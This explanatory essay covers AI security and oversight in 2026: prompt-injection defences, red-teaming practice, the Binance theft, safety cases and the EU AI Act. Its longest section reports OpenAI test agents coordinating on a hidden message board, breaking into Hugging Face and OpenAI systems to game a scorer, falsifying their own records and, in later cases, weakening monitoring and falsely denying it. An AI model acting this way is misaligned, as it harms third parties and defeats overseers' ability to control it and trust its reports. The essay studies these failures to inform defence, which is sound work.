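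Attackers can also try the same attack on many people. If a message fools one assistant in a thousand and reaches 10,000 of them, the sender can expect about ten successes. Attacks on Opus 5 working in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real use, the model could still be vulnerable in up to about 2.3% of situations.

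OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Schneier thinks it is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking particular kinds. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise product designers to assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, including any private information it has been shown.

### Defences in the product

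The simplest precaution is to give an assistant only the access its job requires, which security engineers call least privilege. A newsletter summariser can have permission to read one folder and no permission to send anything. It might still write about marigolds, but it couldn't read Maria's other letters. However, many people want an assistant because it can read everything and reply for them, and this defence makes the assistant much less useful to them.

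Limiting access also helps with faults outside the model, which alignment training can't fix. Microsoft's red team found that a video-processing AI product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, which could have let an attacker reach the company's internal resources. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment that couldn't reach the network.

A second approach keeps trusted instructions apart from untrusted content. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft isolates untrusted text with a technique called spotlighting and also uses a detector for attacks. Microsoft also developed FIDES, which relies on information flow control. In such a design, ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that the rules forbid for data from that source, even if the model has been completely fooled.

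*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) measured the drawbacks of this kind of protection. Its design, CaMeL, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted text and can extract facts from it, but can't use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program and checks each action against a set of rules.

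If Maria asks CaMeL to send the club's minutes to the address in Anna's email, the email can supply an address but can't add a new step, such as forwarding Maria's bank statements. The address could still be wrong, so the software checks whether that recipient is allowed to see the minutes. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, while an unprotected assistant completed 84%. For a bank, the added security would probably make that loss worthwhile. The guarantee covers only actions and the movement of data, so a malicious email could still distort a summary.

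A product can also ask its user before it sends a message, pays a bill or deletes a file. This works only if the questions are specific and fairly rare. "Send these three files to this address?" gives Maria a chance to notice something wrong. If she gets fifty such questions a day, she will probably start approving them without reading them.

Banning accounts helps against phishers and hackers who use an AI company's own products, but it does much less against attackers who plant instructions in text that an assistant reads. The misused account belongs to the victim, and the attacker may not have one. The company can still search for the same suspicious text across many users' conversations.

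### What red teams were testing

A red team that only looks for forbidden answers can miss a prompt injection attack, because the assistant's reply may look harmless while the damage happens in a tool it used. Critics had already complained that red teaming was too vague to show whether a product was safe.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red teaming exercises, including those for Bing Chat and GPT-4, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming was, who should do it, what attackers could be assumed to do, or what should happen afterwards. Crowd workers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only three of the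 six exercises, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of them.

All six exercises found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues suggested that internal teams might have a conflict of interest, and that outsiders more willing to recommend stopping a release often lacked the power to stop it. They concluded that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

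Yet they also found that in every case red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They objected that people concluded too much from the exercises. They proposed questions to settle in advance, such as which version is under test, whether the testers' resources match a real attacker's, and who must fix the problems found. Their evidence covers only what companies had made public by early 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, which shows that testing before release can now change a company's plans.

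### Lessons from Microsoft's products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Drawing on that work, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the damage that could happen in a particular product and working backwards to how an attacker might cause it. A tester who starts from a favourite jailbreak may spend weeks on something that hardly matters in that product.

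They also found that simple methods often worked at least as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. Academic attacks often require full access to a model, which few real attackers of a commercial product have. Some of the team's most effective operations combined several modest weaknesses in different parts of a product. One of these operations extracted users' private data through a combination of weaknesses that testing each part separately could have missed.

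Automation lets the team try many more attacks, but Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to choose which risks to test and judge the difficult results. A language model can recognise hate speech fairly well, but it judges specialised medical or weapons-related content less reliably. The team also poses as users who mean no harm, including people in distress. In one test for gender bias, it asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying their sex, repeated each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand.

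Bullwinkel and colleagues think the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, so they aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth. The goal is sensible, but their paper doesn't measure how much Microsoft's testing raised that cost. The red team only identifies risks, and the people who build each product have to fix them.

### Specifications, realistic attackers and whole systems

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, written for the AI company Scale AI, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) make a similar case to researchers. They want red teams to test a product against a clear specification of what it should and shouldn't do. Testers need this specification to judge whether a violent scene is a failure, because a tool that helps novelists might reasonably write a scene that a mathematics tutor for children should refuse.

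A product can meet its specification perfectly and still harm people, a problem Wang and colleagues partly recognise. For example, a company might benefit from an addictive chatbot that is bad for vulnerable users. Character.AI's trouble came largely from what its product was meant to be. Wang and colleagues therefore also want testers to look for harms the specification leaves out, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm when the company disagrees.

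They also want testers to assume a realistic attacker. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot can't send unlimited, openly malicious requests, because the company may ban them or fix the flaw. For a downloadable model, testers should assume, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, that the attacker can retrain it. Attackers also hold long conversations, in which defences against a single harmful message often fail.

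Finally, Wang and colleagues want tests to cover the whole "system", which for them includes monitoring, staff, users and surroundings. For example, an assistant that saves a password in a browser may be doing something fine on a personal computer, but the same action may be dangerous on a library computer. Red teams should also try to complete a forbidden task while evading the monitoring. Monitoring helps most when misuse builds up over many requests, so it is less useful against an injected instruction that makes the assistant send out a confidential file in one step.

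They also warn against trusting scores. A tester who finds one jailbreak and stops will report a 100% success rate. If the same tester adds 99 failed attempts, the rate falls to 1%, although the model is just as vulnerable. The rates in the table above are more informative because the models faced the same benchmark, but they still depend on which attacks the benchmark includes.

### Why models still need their own tests

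Testing the model is still useful because if a model readily obeys instructions in documents, every product that lets it read documents inherits the fault. Wang and colleagues note that a flaw in one product can expose many others when the attack relies on a general principle. Small companies may have no red team. If 1,000 companies build on the same model, its developer can reduce the danger for all of them with one improvement, while 1,000 separate repairs would take far longer and some would never happen.

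Improvements to a model can also help in situations its developer didn't plan for. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, but its red team found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team tested only four languages, so this may not hold for less common ones.

Wang and colleagues also want testers to check each safeguard separately, because a strong safeguard can hide a weakness in another. The whole product still needs testing because permissions, tools and users change, and because models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

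### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) reports that they had spent months getting into its systems. The FBI blamed North Korea. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays the company's account that the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own AI tools.

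People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance hack. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees' "vibe coding", which means having AI write software from loose instructions. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reports Eric Schiffer's warning that the theft signals a coming wave of AI hacking. But the security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only novelty was the hijacked tool, which was Binance's own AI, and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps.

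Segal's reading fits the outline of the theft better, since criminals were using false job offers and tampered software long before language models. But the AI tool was a new step, and it may have made the theft possible if it gave the thieves access they couldn't have got otherwise. If it only saved them time, they would probably have succeeded without it.

Most of Binance's repairs did not involve changing a model. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. Its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets, which leaves a gap of about $127 million.

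The theft supports Wang and colleagues' recommendation that some testers act as an intruder who has already logged in to a company's workspace, whether or not prompt injection played any part. A model trained to distrust instructions in emails may still obey an intruder using an employee's account, because the orders seem to come from someone entitled to give them. What the intruder can then do depends on the access the company has given the tool.

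## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: harm without a malicious user

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing, and no one had given them orders like those the Binance thieves gave to someone else's AI tool.

### The objection and an early reply

Several readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay objected that a model might act maliciously without a user asking it to. One thought the essay had confused the claim that a good model may not be enough for safety with the claim that a bad model is harmless, which doesn't follow. This reader added that checking the model is one of the few useful things to do for anyone who takes the danger of a model acting maliciously on its own seriously.

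Narayanan and colleagues had already answered a similar worry in a note to their essay on alignment. They saw no reason to think a rogue AI would ever be more capable than people using AI to do harm, so society would have to prepare for well-funded malicious users long before rogue AI. Since alignment can't stop those users, they called the question of whether it would stop a rogue AI "moot". Yet in the same essay, they expect alignment to become more important as AI systems get more autonomy.

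Their reply assumes that defences against human attackers will be ready in time and will also work against a rogue AI. A bank that can keep out criminals who have the best AI can probably keep out an equally capable rogue model. But an AI company's newest model starts out on the company's own computers, may run without safety filters, and may not yet be available to criminals. All three were true of the main model in the July incident.

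### What happened in July 2026

Most of the detail comes from two accounts published on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two staff of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have and let some reason for far longer than customers can. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.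 According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, also took part.

The isolation failed on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where others could find it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using this message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly took part.

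METR found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. Early coverage, including Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, had said that the models were trying to steal the answers. The agents had soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without completing the tasks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they got the text as well. The break-in did nothing for their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check and the agents could have submitted the text they already had.

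The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines, and copied some private data and posted part of it publicly. They also took credentials for the company's internal messaging and code, and misused an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal and an account at another company. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. An attacker with that much access who wanted to shut Hugging Face down or demand a ransom could have done far more damage.

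Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered a security alert. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two incidents might be connected.

Agents had left messages for one another during training as early as 12 May, 68 days before the alert, and an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. The people who dealt with a related breakdown on 5 July didn't grasp the significance of those messages. Their repairs happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and the agents built another board.

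METR's investigation was independent, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed questions did not cover how effective the safeguards were or how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators had to examine about 1,300 very long records and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also considered the risk that their report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a commenter called the investigation's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American plane-crash investigators get.

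### A failure of alignment or of security

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that AI safety researchers and security specialists explain the attack differently. The safety researchers mostly see a failure of alignment, which they expect to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while the security specialists mostly blame a company that neglected basic precautions.

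The best evidence for a failure of alignment is that many agents knew they were exceeding their task, and most of them went ahead. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." By contrast, a model asked for a phishing email often can't tell what the email is for.

OpenAI's training seems to have encouraged this. When the company re-examined a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that complex cheating and forbidden probing of computer systems became more common as training continued. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

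The agents also trusted one another too readily. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it thought this was unauthorised. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, and it treated the message as permission. This resembles prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another of OpenAI's agents instead of an outside attacker. But some agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and left.

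Much of the evidence that security failed comes from OpenAI itself. It already used AI monitors to check agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found in a new test that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could make models over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task.

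METR did not check these claims, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. The company had also improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they might work less well against an unfamiliar attack. Still, it would be surprising if monitoring had made no difference, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing.

The design of the test contributed too. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, at least some of which were impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. A better test would have given agents an acceptable way to stop.

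OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. But ordinary work also includes impossible tasks, such as recovering a file that no longer exists, and an agent has to be able to give up on them. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that OpenAI's agents had also used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and had attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious software.

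Both diagnoses can be right, because fixing either problem would have helped. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an attack. The chance that at least one does so is about 86%. If better training or instructions make each agent a hundred times less likely to start one, the chance falls to about 2%. But a company that runs a hundred tests of that size is back at 86%, and one agent may be enough if others follow it. The company therefore also needs to limit what any agent can reach. (The starting figures are invented, and real agents influence one another, as these did.)

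### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that these incidents are mainly about security. But they don't think companies can simply apply 30-year-old methods. AI control refers to measures that stop an agent from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that more capable agents will need better ones. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies and governments invest enough in it.

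They share the safety researchers' sense of urgency and support many of the same policies, but don't accept that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They would identify specific dangers and build defences against each. Cyberattacks are urgent because agents can carry them out on their own, while biological risks and military AI need separate defences. They also think extra spending would achieve more on control than on alignment.

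They want investment in three areas:

- research on controlling more capable agents
- turning existing research into tools that companies can use
- changes within companies so that staff actually use those tools

The third would probably have helped most in July, since OpenAI already had monitors and wasn't using them on these tests. Kapoor and Narayanan also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They think standards for how the companies are run are an important way to control the pace of development.

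This is a substantial change of emphasis. In April 2025 they argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They now say that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI progress is, which led them to underestimate how quickly models could improve at hacking.

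However, they think their "continuity hypothesis" has held up. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. They are unsure whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, but think the possibility is serious enough to require urgent action.

The July incident supports the case for control, because OpenAI had useful safeguards and left them off. It is harder to show that the next dollar should go to control instead of alignment. The monitors read a model's reasoning, so they depend on the model continuing to write down what it intends. Whether it does so is partly a result of training, and a model that learned to hide its intentions would weaken the control measures too.

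METR found that at least 20% of the agents it examined already showed interest in concealing their actions by tampering with their own records, and that about 7% had falsified small parts of them. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the records its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed little or no sign of trying to fool people, though the same skills could be used against human overseers.

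The incident is also weaker evidence for continuity than it appears. People learned about these agents because the agents were bad at hiding, so better-hidden misbehaviour would be missing from the evidence. OpenAI's problem became public only because of a break-in at another company, two months after the first messages.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, had already disputed the earlier version of this position. Its reply to the April 2025 essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejected the idea that control is enough without alignment. Whether it is enough depends largely on how capable agents become. If they remain about as good as skilled human intruders, a company can restrict and watch them much as it would a dishonest employee, but if they become far better than the people and programs guarding them, they may find weaknesses faster than anyone can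 repair them. This objection applies less to the September essay, because a company can spend its next dollar on control without believing that control will always be enough.

Commentators also disagree about whether to call the behaviour "rogue". *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026, written with Nobel Suhendra) rejects that description but accepts that AIs pose risks. Platformer complained in July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Whatever the behaviour is called, the practical question is whether an agent will stay within its permissions.

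### Cheating rates, and models that recognise a test

Models can behave very differently in the same tests. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
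| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as Astra and about eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model. The gap between the best and worst models is similar in size to the hundredfold improvement that OpenAI reports from adding its products' instructions and software, though the two tests measure different behaviour. A business choosing an agent should therefore consider both the model and the instructions and software around it.

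Much cheating is minor, such as looking up an answer on a public website, so these rates don't measure how often a model would attack another company. Even at Astra's rate, a million runs of ordinary work would include about 8,000 cases of cheating.

GPT-6.2 Astra may behave differently in ordinary work, though. According to its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testers therefore have more reason to doubt their results for the model with the best score on Gray Swan's tracker.

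Suppose a model cheats in 0.5% of runs when it recognises a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.95%, but customers will see 5%. Gray Swan's results don't show that Astra's score comes from such a difference. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. The agents in July knew they were being tested, and their attempts to work out how they would be scored led to the attack. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they also have to watch how the model behaves in real use.

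### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, by Shah and colleagues, calls for both alignment and control. Its first line of defence against misalignment is alignment training, which becomes difficult when people can no longer judge the model's work unaided. In ExploitGym, for example, an answer could look right even though the agent had cheated to get it. The plan therefore calls for "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people understand and criticise what a model has done, so that they reward the right behaviour. It also calls for training the model on a wide range of situations, so that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar ones.

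The second line is access limits and monitoring, where the company treats the model much like an employee who might be working against it. Research on how models work internally can support both lines by helping developers find faults in training and monitors recognise trouble.

In July, OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the wrong behaviour, and many of its outside safeguards were off. Its repairs since then fit into the same two lines:

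| Problem in July | Change to training | Change outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents kept working on impossible tasks | Reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Stop running ExploitGym |
| Agents cheated | Grade how an agent did a task as well as its answer | Monitor reasoning in training and testing |
| Agents obeyed other agents | Teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions | Isolate agents more strictly |
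| Staff missed early signs | None | Alert staff automatically and set clearer rules for who can stop a run |

For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Alignment training can't provide that rule. But the rule doesn't make an agent less likely to cheat, and a company with too many alerts may struggle to investigate them properly.

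The two lines of defense can still share a weakness. For example, the messages that misled the agents might also mislead a monitor built from the same model. A company can check the second line separately by having a red team make a model try to cause damage and seeing whether the safeguards stop it. This test would work even if the company didn't know whether the model was aligned.

### Further incidents, a lawsuit and internal models

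OpenAI faced demands for more information from the start. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions while the investigation continued. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clem Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement more publicity than an admission of fault.

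By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Nineteen cases are few compared with the number of agents OpenAI runs, but they make it harder to regard the July incident as an isolated accident.

One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was a fault in how OpenAI discovered or reported incidents, and training the agent better could not have corrected it.

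On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. These cases are a problem for anyone who would rely mainly on control, because a monitor is much less useful if the agent it watches can weaken it.

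California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Hutchins had pointed out that hacking law usually depends on whether someone knowingly broke into a system, which is hard to apply when nobody intended the attack. California's claim instead concerns what OpenAI should have foreseen. This is closer to the liability that Kapoor and Narayanan want, though they want lawmakers to settle the question in advance.

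Meanwhile, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep their most powerful models internal. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

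The July attack supports Anthropic's point, because the main model involved was already internal and only a few OpenAI staff used it. Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, unless someone steals it. It also makes the model easier to withdraw, and OpenAI had stopped all use of its research model by 25 July. But a misaligned agent can still do harm from inside the company, especially if the company protects its experiments less carefully than its products.

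## The EU AI Act and safety cases: rules for the whole system

The attack on Hugging Face required several faults at once, in OpenAI's training, test design and security. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have long explained accidents as combinations of faults, and their approach offers a way to decide who should be responsible for what.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the best-known version of this view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She points out that a serious accident can happen even when every component works as designed, because machines, people and organisations can interact in harmful ways. She therefore treats safety as a problem of control, and asks who or what should keep the system out of dangerous states and whether they have the information and authority to do it.

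Roel Dobbe applied Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that design choices about the model alone can't make an AI system safe, and that the analysis has to include the setting, the people affected and the institutions around them. Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion two years later, but Leveson's tradition also includes a method.

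Suppose a clinic buys a tool that uses a general language model to read patients' notes and draft prescriptions, which a doctor then approves. A very short version of the analysis might look like this:

| Step | In the clinic |
|---|---|
| Loss to prevent | A medicine seriously injures a patient |
| Hazard, a state that could lead to the loss | A patient is about to receive a medicine they are allergic to |
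| Unsafe action | The tool drafts penicillin for an allergic patient and the doctor approves it |
| Constraint | No prescription goes to the pharmacy if it conflicts with the patient's allergies |
| Check | Separate software compares each prescription with the allergy list, and the clinic tests it monthly with invented patients |

The analyst then asks what could cause the unsafe action. The model might miss an allergy in the notes, which better training could help prevent. But the notes might not mention the allergy because another hospital recorded it, in which case a perfect model could write the same draft. Or the doctor might have 200 drafts to approve that day and stop reading them. Red teaming the model could reveal only the first cause. Training still helps when the record is missing, because a well-trained model would flag the lack of allergy information to the doctor instead of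 treating the patient as having no allergies.

Suppose two of the 200 daily drafts conflict with a patient's allergy. A careful doctor who catches 90% of the conflicts misses one every five days, while a rushed doctor who catches 40% misses more than one a day. Software that stops 95% of the remaining conflicts would cut the rushed doctor's misses to about one every 17 days. But if the allergy is missing from the record, the model, the doctor and the software will probably all miss the conflict.

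### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers call this a common cause failure. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) think AI developers should borrow this idea, among others. The paper calls traditional safety engineering "downstream" because it examines a product in a particular use. A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, needs limits on how hard it can push a frail resident. In a factory, the most important safeguard for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

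"Upstream" safety is the work AI companies do on a general model, such as testing whether it could help make a biological weapon or escape human control. Downstream engineers trace how particular faults could cause particular harms. McDermid and colleagues know of no comparable science for upstream work, which relies mainly on testing what a model can do and repeatedly improving it.

They want upstream developers and downstream engineers to share information with each other. Developers could use the methods for finding common cause failures to judge whether several safeguards around a model are independent. Engineers could use what developers know about a model's limits. For example, if the developer tells the maker of the clinic's tool that the model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, the maker can add a check on units.

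Even good upstream information can't replace analysis of a particular use. Car makers have a standard for assessing a component without knowing where it will go. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and covering every possible arrangement proved harder than analysing one actual design. A general language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

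### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. For the clinic, the main claim might be that the tool is safe enough to draft prescriptions for adults. The argument would cover how the model, the software check and the doctor together keep the risk low, and how they might fail together. The evidence would include test results, records of near misses and the number of drafts each doctor has to review. If the clinic started treating children, who need different doses, it would need a new argument.

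Google DeepMind and Anthropic both include safety cases in their safety policies, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published templates. Feakins, Habli and Morgan say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that departures from established practice have weakened this work.

Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, whereas an aviation safety case begins with the design and continues until the aircraft goes out of service. Most of the AI cases in effect argue that the model is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft makers also test, but their confidence comes mostly from the engineering decisions they made during development. Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the arguments. One template went straight from the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack to the evidence, without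 explaining why that evidence was enough.

Clymer and colleagues, whose framework many of the other criticised papers use, had already partly addressed this criticism. They said that they were concentrating on release decisions and that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about continuing training. Other researchers have proposed a separate safety case for the first stage of training, but Feakins and colleagues object that separate documents can miss how one stage affects another.

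AI developers don't design a model part by part as an engineer designs an engine, so they have to rely more on testing the result. This is a reason for less confidence in the result and doesn't justify starting the safety case late, though developers could argue that it does. The July attack supports the critics here because it happened during testing and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A safety case written for release would not have existed for that model.

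Some AI safety researchers doubt the whole approach. Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a company could stop testing once it had one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout a system's life. They agree that a bad one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company has already decided. (Habli also co-wrote the paper on upstream and downstream safety, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of traditional engineering.)

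### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives separate duties to the developer of a general model, the company that builds a product on it, and the organisation that uses the product.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models. Developers of less capable general models have lighter duties, but they too must give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

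The Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or score exams. The clinic's tool would probably be high-risk too. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm's guide, explains that AI medical devices count as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess them, as it does for most. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the clinic's own duties.

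| Who | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general model, if it is among the most capable | Adversarial testing, reducing risks, incident reports, documentation for the tool's maker | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Maker of the clinic's tool | Risk management, good data, accuracy, logs, a design that allows human oversight, monitoring after sale | From 2 August 2028 |
| Clinic | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months, suspend it if it seems dangerous | From 2 August 2028 |

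The last two dates are new. They come from an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law postponed the rules for high-risk products by a year, and those for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have still published only one of the standards.

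So in December 2026 the EU can enforce testing of the most capable models, but most of its rules for high-risk products and their users don't yet apply. Leveson's approach would suggest roughly the reverse order. However, ordinary device law already covers the clinic's tool, so patients have some protection.

The delay could also last beyond August 2028. If the maker sells its first copy before then, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change, though systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. Replacing the language model would presumably count as a significant change, which might discourage the maker from switching to a safer one.

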